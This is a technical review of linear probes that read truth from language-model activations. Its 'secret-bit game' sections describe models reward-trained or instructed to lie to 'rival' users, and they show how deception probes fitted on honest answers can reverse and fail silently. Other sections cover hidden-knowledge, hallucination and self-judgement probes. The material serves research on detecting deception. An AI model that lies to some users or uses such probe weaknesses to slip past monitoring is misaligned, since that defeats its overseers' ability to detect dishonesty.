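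These figures are for carefully chosen layers. Probes in later layers sometimes copied the model's output, unlike those in the middle layers. Mallen and colleagues therefore use the earliest layer where the probe does nearly as well on Alice's questions as it does in the best layer. Applying this rule requires only honest answers, but the preference for an early layer came partly from seeing how probes at different depths did on Bob's prompts.

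They also compared each probe's score on Alice's easy questions with its score on Bob's hard ones. For probes trained with labels, a good score on Alice's questions was a poor predictor of the score on Bob's. We would expect this if truthful contexts underspecify what a probe learns, as they remark.

### The secret-bit game

In the quirky models, Bob's answers are sometimes right by accident, but Jayabahu uses a setting in which the false answer is always the opposite of the true one. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit's value. A model that plays the game well tells an ally the bit and tells a rival the opposite. It replies with a single letter, using a code given in the question, such as L for 0 and K for 1.

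Each trial has four labels. The table shows them for this example.

| Label | What it records | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer the game calls for | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the letter for that answer is the first (0) or second (1) of the pair in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The model's actual answer, converted back to a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

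The code's letters and their meanings change at random on every trial, so the token label is almost uncorrelated with the action label. Without the code, the model would reply with the digit itself, and a probe that only predicted the next character would look the same as one that read the intended answer.

On ally trials, truth and action are always equal, so fitting a probe to either label is the same calculation and produces the same weights. Affirmative sentences misled earlier probes in a similar way, though they fixed the sentence's polarity rather than the listener's role.

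On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, which fixes the relation between their AUROCs. Take any pair of rival trials, one with bit 1 and one with bit 0. If the trial with bit 1 scores higher, the pair counts towards the AUROC for truth. If the trial with bit 0 scores higher, it counts towards the AUROC for action, because the game calls for the answer 1 on that trial. Each pair counts towards exactly one of the two, and ties are split equally, so

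AUROC for action = 1 − AUROC for truth.

Jayabahu checked this identity in 751 measurements and found no deviation beyond rounding error. The identity follows from the labels alone, so it would hold for any model.

### Fitting on allies and rivals together

For the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns points. The model earned 1 point for a true answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false one. With rivals, it earned 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a true one. After training, it lied to rivals on every trial.

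At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. By the identity above, the same probe scored 0.994 for detecting the answer the game called for. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials with truth labels scored 1.000 in all three runs.

The true bit was therefore still readable when the ally-fitted probe seemed to show the opposite. A low AUROC like this does not mean a model has erased the truth from its activations. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) report below-chance average scores for deception probes after reinforcement learning. Jayabahu neither disputes nor reproduces these results.

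Mixed fitting works because the true answer differs from the prescribed answer on the rival trials. A probe that tracked the prescribed answer would get all of those trials wrong, so fitting would move the weights away from it. Reversing the ally-fitted probe would not work, because it would then be wrong about allies. In the four reward-trained models Jayabahu compared, the two probes' weights point about 55 degrees apart at the last layer, whereas a reversal would put them 180 degrees apart.

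However, the comparison is confounded by training set size. The mixed-fitted probe had 700 examples and the ally-fitted one about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. The results show that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The study also did not keep the mixed-fitted probes' AUROCs on held-out ally trials, so it does not establish that one such probe works for both roles.

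### Probes that did not reverse

When two labels are perfectly aliased, a probe could follow either one, but it won't necessarily follow the wrong one. The table shows last-layer AUROCs for truth on rival trials, both for models that learned from rewards to lie and for models that were only instructed to lie to rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
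| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The models in the last two rows had learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was. That answer was false about half the time, which makes the models look like occasional liars. A probe that followed the prescribed answer would have scored near 0 on these models, and one that followed their constant answer would have scored about 0.5. The actual scores were much higher, so these ally-fitted probes carried information about the bit.

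The two Llama models started from the same weights and were trained on the same task, but with different step and batch sizes. One model's probe reversed and the other's did not. Probes fitted on either model's honest answers would have had the same labels and the same ambiguity.

How often a model lies does not by itself predict its probe's score. The instructed Gemma lied to rivals less than 80% of the time, yet its probe reversed almost completely. In a version of the game without the letter code, an instructed Mistral model lied to rivals every time, and its probe scored 0.970. But the model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it had not really learned to treat the two differently. In every recorded case where a model was truthful to at least 98% of allies and lied to at least 99% of rivals, the probe scored 0.056 or less. Jayabahu describes this as a pattern in these experiments,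 not a rule.

The change can also come late in training. In three training runs with Llama-3.1-8B, the last-layer AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals at least 90% of the time. In one run, it was 0.828 when the lie rate was 95.9% and 0.372 when the rate was 96.4%. A developer who tested the probe on real lies earlier in that run would have found nothing wrong.

Probes in the middle layers were again more reliable. In the main Gemma experiment, the ally-fitted probe still worked at layer 16 of 42 and failed only in later layers. In the Llama training runs, middle-layer probes still classified at least 86% of rival trials correctly after the last-layer probe had reversed. But in the Llama model that lied to every rival, the ally-fitted probe was perfect only at layers 10 to 13 of 32, and no one could have identified that range from ally trials alone.

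### Refitted and frozen probes

When researchers compare a model under different conditions and fit a new probe for each one, a difference in scores may come from a change in the model's activations or in the probe.

Jayabahu separated the two with Llama-3.1-8B and 15 wordings of an instruction about rivals. The wordings ranged from asking the model to consider whether revealing the value was wise to requiring a lie every time. The model's weights stayed the same. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and used it unchanged to score the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also fitted a new probe on the ally trials under each wording.

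Across wordings, the frozen probe's AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while the refitted probes' ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted probes' results alone would suggest that some wordings made the model conceal the truth. Under the strictest wording, both the refitted and frozen probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

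Differences in the model's behaviour do not explain why the refitted probes' scores varied so widely. Under two of the wordings, the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, yet the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

The frozen probe was also fitted only on ally trials, so it had the same ambiguity as the others. It happened to generalise in the right direction, but no one could have known that from its perfect record on honest answers. This is the clearest evidence that such a record is not enough to show that a probe reads the truth, because both probes had one, and they read the same activations from the same model.

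### When the model has to work out the bit

In the main game, the prompt states the secret bit. A probe that recovers it may be reading a leftover copy of the prompt, which would not help much in finding out what the model has concluded. Jayabahu therefore made a version in which the model must infer the bit. One prompt says that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is therefore 0. Either changing "fewer" to "more" or swapping the two numbers would make it 1.

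Getting the bit right requires combining the order of the numbers with the direction of the rule. No weighted sum of those two facts can do this, because each one reverses the effect of the other. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, both facts were perfectly readable at layers 8 and 16, while the mixed-fitted probe was still near chance on the bit. It reached 1.000 by layer 24. A stated bit was readable by layer 4, so the delay suggests that the model computed the inferred bit over successive layers.

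The probe also worked on new wording. When fitted on two of four prompt templates and then frozen, it scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards. But the new templates required the same kind of comparison, so this does not show that the probe would detect the truth in other kinds of inference. Mixed-fitted probes from the original game did not transfer reliably to this one. In the reward-trained Gemma, such a probe scored as low as 0.282, while a newly fitted one reached 1.000. A frozen probe is better for testing whether the same reading holds across conditions, while a refitted probe is better for testing whether the information is present.

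A control experiment reproduced the negation failure in a new form. When every prompt in the fitting data used the "more" rule, the bit was whether the first number was larger, and a probe could read it perfectly at layer 8. On prompts with the opposite rule, the same frozen probe scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, because it had learned to compare the numbers without taking the rule into account.

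When the model had to infer the bit, choosing a middle layer would not have made the ally-fitted probe work on rival trials. In one run with the instructed Gemma, that probe scored between 0.374 and 0.551 on those trials at every layer tested, including layers where the mixed-fitted probe scored perfectly. However, this model lied to only 54.5% of rivals and answered only 73.3% of allies correctly. All three attempts to train a model with rewards to play this version failed. So no run with an inferred bit showed the near-complete reversal seen in the main experiment.

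### A readable bit and a used one

Even a probe that reads the truth perfectly may not reveal what the model relies on. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he does not believe them or use them when he buys shares. On this view, activations that carry information about the truth count as a belief only if the model uses them.

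Jayabahu tested whether the model uses a probe's direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs. In the reward-trained Gemma, steering along the mixed-fitted direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times the typical size of the activations.

Steering along the ally-fitted direction changed the model's answers more than steering along the mixed-fitted direction, even though the mixed-fitted probe read the truth better. In an instructed Gemma, steering at layer 32 along the ally-fitted direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93% on rival trials where the bit was 1. With the mixed-fitted direction, the range was 37% to 52%.

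The model must use the bit somewhere, since it could not otherwise reliably give rivals the opposite answer. Steering also applied the same push on every trial, so a change in the answers could come from a general bias towards 0 or 1. Jayabahu removed the mixed-fitted direction as well, and the model's behaviour hardly changed. But a new probe could still read the bit perfectly from the remaining activations, so this result is no evidence either way about whether the model uses the bit.

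### Where the labelled lies would come from

The model answers with a single letter, and the probes read the activations just before it writes that letter. A deceptive report or a long conversation has no single position like this, and a false answer there is seldom the exact opposite of the true one. Jayabahu did not test mixed fitting on tasks like these.

Mixed fitting also requires examples of lies labeled with the true answers. These are easy to get in the game because the experimenter sets the bit. A developer who suspects that a model is hiding something has no such examples from that model until someone catches it lying.

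Mallen and colleagues tried a detector that avoids this requirement. It learns how probe scores normally vary across layers on Alice's easy questions, then flags any question whose pattern looks unusual. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.95. They were nearly perfect on most tasks where the model had learned to answer differently for Bob, and weaker on three where it mostly had not. A flag means only that the model's processing is unusual in some way. The experiment always compared the same kinds of question under two names, so it does not show how often a harmless change of subject or format would trigger a flag.

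## When a probe and an answer to a factual question disagree, which is right?

The model in the secret-bit game gives rivals false answers because its training rewarded it for doing so. But most false answers to factual questions are simply mistakes. If a probe on a model's activations favours a different answer from the one the model gave, the model may have knowledge that it failed to use, or the probe may be wrong.

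### Confabulation, heterogeneity and "deception"

By 2023, several studies had found that probes were slightly more accurate on factual questions than the models' own answers, and some researchers took this to mean that models say things they "know" to be false. Liu and colleagues tested this interpretation by examining the cases where probe and model disagreed. They used GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), which are far weaker than current models, so the study is now useful mainly for how it classifies disagreements.

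They used yes-or-no questions drawn from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions cut down to the correct answer and one wrong one (SciQ), and true and false claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK). They compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe on the last layer and tried combining the two.

| Questions | Model | Model's answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
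| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

With only two possible answers, exactly one side is right whenever the probe and the model disagree. If they disagree on a share *D* of questions and the probe's accuracy is higher by *g*, then

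chance that the probe is right, given a disagreement = 1/2 + g/(2D).

Suppose GPT-J and its probe disagreed on 20% of questions. The probe would be right in 61% of the disagreements on SciQ, where it is more accurate by 4.5 percentage points, but in only 52% of those on BoolQ, where it is more accurate by 0.7. A small lead in overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the probe is right in a given disagreement.

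Confidence gives more guidance, and Liu and colleagues use it to sort disagreements into three types. In confabulation, the model has high confidence in a wrong answer while the probe has low confidence. In heterogeneity, the probe and the model's answers do well on different groups of questions. In "deception", the model has high confidence in the wrong answer and the probe has high confidence in the right one. They take the word "deception" from earlier work and don't claim that the model intends to deceive.

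Most disagreements were of the first two sorts. Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also produced many probe errors. GPT-J's own answers on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, about what guessing would give, so a probe that contradicts them doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the pattern of disagreements.

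Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration. A predictor is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while the models' answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. In a typical disagreement, the model might therefore give "yes" a probability of 95% while the probe gives "no" a probability of 55%, which means the probe has found little evidence either way.

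The comparison also gave the probes an advantage, because they learned from labelled examples and the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same kind of examples, its answers were 6.9 points more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, though the probe remained 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Differences in training can therefore explain at least part of the apparent gap between the knowledge encoded in a model and its answers.

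To combine the two, they took a weighted average of the probabilities:

p(combined) = λ · p(probe) + (1 − λ) · p(model),

and chose the weight λ on 500 separate questions from each dataset. Suppose λ is 0.5. On one question the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45 and the model gives it 0.90, and on another the probe gives it 0.90 and the model 0.40. Each gets one question wrong, but the averages are 0.675 and 0.65, so the combination gets both right. This works when whichever side is wrong is also unsure. The gains on SciQ suggest that this was often so, and that the final answer draws on information that the probe misses.

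### Reading at the answer itself

Early probes may also have read activations in the wrong place. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", a probe on the last token reads activations after "Hartford", the word that makes the answer right or wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer freely. They used a language model to locate the exact answer in each response and trained probes there to predict whether the answer was correct.

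On TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, this raised the probe's AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.71 at the last token to 0.85. The best method based on the model's outputs scored 0.75; the methods tested included the model's probability of calling its own answer true. The probe's lead was much larger on Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes make a model misread a pronoun (0.92 against 0.59), and on maths problems (0.92 against 0.71). For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe's lead on TriviaQA was small (0.83 against 0.79).

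Some of the probe's score comes from predicting whether the model is likely to get the question right, rather than from checking its answer. A probe at the end of the question, before Mistral had written a word, can only make that prediction, and it already scored 0.76 on TriviaQA. Probing at the answer instead raised the score by 0.09 for Mistral and 0.06 for Llama.

The probes also transferred poorly. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but simply taking the lowest token score within the answer usually did about as well. Probes beat this baseline mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The scoring was also generous, because they reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. A probe that ranked answers backwards would therefore have counted as a success,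 as in the tests of CCS.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether models encode the right answer even when they give a wrong one. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. Accuracy rose on all three tasks. It hardly changed on trivia questions that the model usually got right, but rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. These groups include questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one.

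Some of these gains come from how the questions were grouped. If researchers select questions the model usually gets wrong, even a random choice among its answers can beat its usual one. But a random choice would rarely pick a correct answer that appears in only a few of 30 samples, so the probe's scores must carry some information about which answer is right.

### Answers that a model never gives

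*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a definition of hidden knowledge. For each question, *K* is the share of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of writing the answer or of calling it correct when asked. Internal scores can use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher *K* than every external one.

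*K* compares answers to the same question, so a probe can't raise its score by recognising which questions are hard. *K* also depends only on how the answers are ranked, so a badly placed cut-off, like the one that accounted for most of the gap Villuri and colleagues found, cannot lower the external score.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model grade them all. A linear probe gave a higher *K* than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its *K* was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama-3-8B to 57% higher for Gemma-2-9B.

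One question put to Gemma was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The correct answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows three scores for each of the six candidate answers.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
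| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Share of the 8 pairs ranked correctly (*K*) | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

The probe's ranking is perfect, but all of its scores are below 0.5, so anyone using the usual cut-off to judge single answers would have rejected both correct ones.

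For 56% of questions, none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was correct. In 9% of questions, the probe still scored the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The probe and the model's answers clearly disagree in these cases, and the probe's training makes the disagreement more informative. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly when it chose the likeliest word at each step. That answer was the correct example, and a wrong answer sampled with high randomness was the incorrect one. "Correct" and "the answer this model would give" were therefore the same label in training, but a probe that had learned only the second could not have ranked first an answer the model never gives.

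Averaged over the three models, the model's usual answer was right on 21.2% of questions. When the list of candidates always included the correct answer, the probe's top choice was right on 32.0%. The probe must therefore have been right on at least about 14% of the questions the model got wrong (10.8 of 78.8 percentage points), even if it was also right on every question the model got right. That is far above chance on a long list of candidates, but the probe still missed most of the questions the model got wrong. When the probe could choose only from answers that the model had produced, its accuracy was 23.7%.

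Gemma had the largest gap in *K*, but when the list included the correct answer, the probe improved its accuracy the least, from 22.7% to 27.6%. Llama had the smallest gap, and its accuracy rose from 22.1% to 34.5%. A large relative gap may reflect a model's poor output scores as much as its knowledge.

Two features of the design may have helped the probe. It was trained on 2,000 labelled questions while the external scores involved no training, the same imbalance that fine-tuning exposed in GPT-2 XL. The researchers also took the answers they added from a database, and the correct training examples matched its wording exactly, so wording could explain some of the probe's success with the added answers.

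A different experiment supports the same conclusion, though the effect is small. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* gave Gemma 3 27B a second attempt at trivia questions. When the model changed a wrong answer, its activations just after the first answer predicted whether the new one would be right (AUROC 0.614). Its stated confidence and other output signals together did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.475).

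### Mistakes made from memory

A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer "Chicago" because its training data often mention the two together. The same association gives the right answer when the question is where he taught law. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about its subject, and that a probe will therefore miss such errors.

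Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed 12,293 factual sentences built from Wikidata, a public database. To sort the wrong completions, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. An unassociated hallucination might be naming a city for a person about whom the model has no information. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

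The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama, as AUROCs.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject (Wikipedia page views) | 0.48 | 0.87 |

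The last row shows why a probe's high score on unassociated errors is weak evidence that it detects truth. Page views don't measure whether an answer is correct, yet they separate these errors from correct answers almost as well as the probes do. Models make most of these errors about obscure people and things. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of completions were unassociated errors and 5% were correct. Among the most popular, 34% were unassociated errors, 14% were associated errors and 52% were correct.

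A detector's overall AUROC would hide its weakness on associated errors, because it is the average of the detector's AUROCs on each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors, so a detector that scored 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest would score 0.89 overall. Among the most popular subjects, where associated errors made up 29% of errors, it would still score 0.86.

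The same difficulty appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new ones, but it also declined 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new ones.

Some of the overlap comes from the sorting method, which counts errors as associated when they depend on the subject about as strongly as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention results. They report that two other interventions, which altered the activations at the subject's name and at the last token, also affected associated errors and correct answers alike. The last-token probe's 0.69 is clearly above chance and the 0.49 from the answer's probability, so the activations still held some information that the output lacked.

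The study also doesn't establish whether Llama had the right answer internally when it made an associated error. If nothing in the model favoured Honolulu over Chicago, "Chicago" was a sincere error, and failing to flag it counts against a probe meant to track truth but not against one meant to track belief.

### Sentences the model wrote itself

Many of the best results for truth probes come from sentences that no model is likely to write. Azaria and Mitchell, whose design several later studies follow, made false statements by swapping in random facts, producing sentences such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) began by repeating that work. Its probe on layer 16 of Llama 2-7B reached an average accuracy of 83% on topics the probe had not been trained on, the same as in the original study.

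They then replaced the false statements with more plausible ones, to which the model assigned almost as high a probability as the true versions. A probe trained on the original sentences now reached 74%, and one trained on the new sentences reached 77%. The loss was moderate, which shows that the probes had learned to do more than spot absurd sentences.

Their last test used sentences the model itself wrote. They asked it each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only the questions it got right about half the time, so true and false answers to the same question were equally common. For one question, Llama wrote both "Guinevere's husband was King Arthur" and "Sir Lancelot was married to Queen Guinevere". Probes trained on such sentences from some quiz websites and tested on sentences from others averaged 56% to 59% across the layers of Llama. Results were similar for OPT-6.7B, an older model,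 and for two other sets of questions.

This selection removes the help that a probe gets from hard questions, which may explain some of the gap between these scores and Orgad and colleagues' TriviaQA scores. It cannot explain the whole gap, because one of the groups where their probe improved accuracy most consisted of questions where the model gave a right and a wrong answer at similar rates, which is nearly the same selection. Orgad and colleagues also used newer models and read the activations at the exact answer, while Servedio and colleagues read them at the last token of the sentence. Until someone tests these differences separately on the same questions, the low scores are better evidence about a particular way of probing than about what the models know.

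### What another model's activations can predict

If a probe measures a model's knowledge, it should need that model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by trying to predict one model's mistakes from another model's activations.

Suppose the target model is Gemma-2-9B. Researchers ask it a question and record whether its answer is correct. One probe predicts this from Gemma's own activations at the end of the question, before it answers. Outside probes make the same prediction from another model's activations on the same question. That model is Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B or an embedding model, which turns text into numbers but does not write answers. All the probes are trained on the same labels, which are Gemma's successes and failures. The researchers measure the AUROC of the probe on Gemma's own activations minus that of the best outside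 probe, averaged over layers.

Ashuach and colleagues did this with each of the three models as the target, on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. On the full test sets, Gemma's own activations had a small advantage for factual questions, while Llama's and Qwen's had none. For maths, no model's own activations did better than the best outside ones. A probe can therefore predict correctness well without having found anything specific to the model it reads.

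But these averages could hide a real difference, because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Averaged over pairs of models, their results matched on 72% to 83% of questions, depending on the dataset. Suppose a probe perfectly predicts whether Llama will be right but contains no information specific to Gemma. If the two models' results match on 80% of questions, the probe will predict Gemma's result correctly on those questions and incorrectly on all the others.

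Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes again on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong, without retraining them. The two models' results are always opposite on these questions, so a probe trained on these questions could have read Llama's result and reversed it, as in the rival trials of the secret-bit game. The table gives the AUROC advantage of a model's own activations, as a range over the datasets.

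| Target | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | Maths, all questions | Maths, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

For facts, each model's own activations now had an advantage on every dataset, and all nine differences were statistically significant. There was still no consistent advantage for maths.

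This is agreement between two models, not between a probe and an answer, but agreeing cases hide the difference in the same way.

Comparing probes on the disagreements may be unfair to the outside probes. On these questions, any information that Llama's activations carry about Llama's own success is misleading, so the outside probe may do worse even if the probe on the target's own activations isn't any good. The target's own activations also beat the embedding model, which partly answers this objection because the embedding model doesn't produce answers and so has no success of its own to predict.

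The advantage is real but small, and the scores are low. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score, which implies scores of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for the probe on Gemma's own activations. The same calculation gives about 0.73 and 0.75 on the full test set. The probe on Gemma's own activations therefore lost most of its power on questions where the models disagreed. Some loss is expected, because these are often questions that each model might answer either way.

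Averaging over layers understates the advantage at the best layers. The advantage for facts is close to zero in early layers and becomes reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, where earlier research locates factual recall. When Ashuach and colleagues used the best layers instead of the average, and added the larger Qwen-3-32B to the outside models, the advantage was between 0.030 and 0.081. With Qwen-3-32B as the target, the layer-averaged advantage was significant on two of the three factual datasets.

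To find out what the probes were using, they also replaced each question with a sentence that only listed its names and nouns. They gave this sentence to the model and trained a probe to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. Because the sentence no longer asked anything, the probes could use only the subject matter, which fits the finding of Cheang and colleagues that probes respond to how familiar a subject is. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, replacing the questions in this way reduced the AUROC to 0.49, presumably because the difficulty of such problems depends on how the quantities relate rather than on their subject matter.

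## Does a correctness probe read the facts or the model's own opinion of its answer?

A probe that predicts whether answers are correct may rely on anything that tends to accompany correct answers, such as an easy question, a familiar subject, or the model's own opinion of its answer. If a model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones, a probe could score well by predicting whether the model endorses an answer, but it would then miss the mistakes that the model is confident about.

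### Four groups of answers

Lu tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The models answered maths problems (5,549) and questions about which actor played a character in a film (17,856). After each answer, Lu asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". A probability of at least 0.7 counted as endorsing the answer, and one of at most 0.3 as rejecting it. Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before the model had seen the follow-up question.

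In Lu's example, the model has to calculate 14 × 14. It answers 197 instead of 196, then gives a probability of 0.86 that it was right. The answer is wrong but the model endorses it, which is one of four possible combinations of correctness and endorsement.

| Group | Answer | Model's judgement | A probe that reads correctness | A probe that reads the model's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Endorsed | High score | High score |
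| B | Correct | Rejected | High score | Low score |
| C | Wrong | Endorsed | Low score | High score |
| D | Wrong | Rejected | Low score | Low score |

A correctness probe and an opinion probe agree on groups A and D, so they can be distinguished only on groups B and C. The correctness probe ranks B above C, and the opinion probe does the reverse. Within these two groups, the correctness label is always the opposite of the model's judgement, as on the rival trials of the secret-bit game, so a probe's AUROC for correctness is 1 minus its AUROC for the model's judgement.

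### Why the usual direction mixes two signals

Write μA for the average activations in group A, and so on. In the clearest cases the model is right and endorses its answer, or is wrong and rejects it. A correctness direction built from these cases is

w(usual) = μA − μD.

Lu splits this into two parts:

w(judgement) = [(μA − μB) + (μC − μD)] / 2

w(correctness) = [(μA − μC) + (μB − μD)] / 2

The judgement direction compares endorsed with rejected answers whose correctness is the same. The correctness direction compares right with wrong answers that the model judged the same way. Adding the two directions cancels μB and μC and leaves μA − μD, which is the usual direction.

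The difference μC − μB equals w(judgement) − w(correctness). The usual direction's average score for endorsed errors therefore exceeds its average score for rejected truths by

|w(judgement)|² − |w(correctness)|².

If the judgement part is longer, the probe tends to rank the errors the model endorses higher. The polarity-sensitive direction *P* caused probe errors on negated sentences in the same way.

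Even w(correctness) may score some errors above some correct answers. Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, and groups A to D averaged (4, 1), (−2, 1), (2, −1) and (−4, −1). The second number alone identifies every correct answer, but w(correctness) is (2, 2), which gives rejected truths a score of −2 and endorsed errors a score of 2. The first number contributes to the direction because it is also higher for correct answers on average, but it varies much more with the model's judgement than with correctness.

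### Results on the conflicting groups

Lu also built a probe from correctness labels alone, by subtracting the average activations for all wrong answers from the average for all correct ones. Lu then froze each direction and tested it on groups B and C from the other subject. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the middle to late layers.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Correctness-only probe: C ranked above B | Judgement direction: predicting judgement | Correctness direction: predicting correctness |
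|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
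| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The correctness-only probe ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected in all eight tests, although its labels did not include the model's opinion. Only the judgement direction transferred to the new subject, and it did so in every test. Some of the correctness probe's scores are so low that it works as a probe of opinion. For Qwen2.5-14B on maths, its score of 0.215 for correctness is equivalent to 0.785 for the model's judgement, slightly better than the judgement direction's own score.

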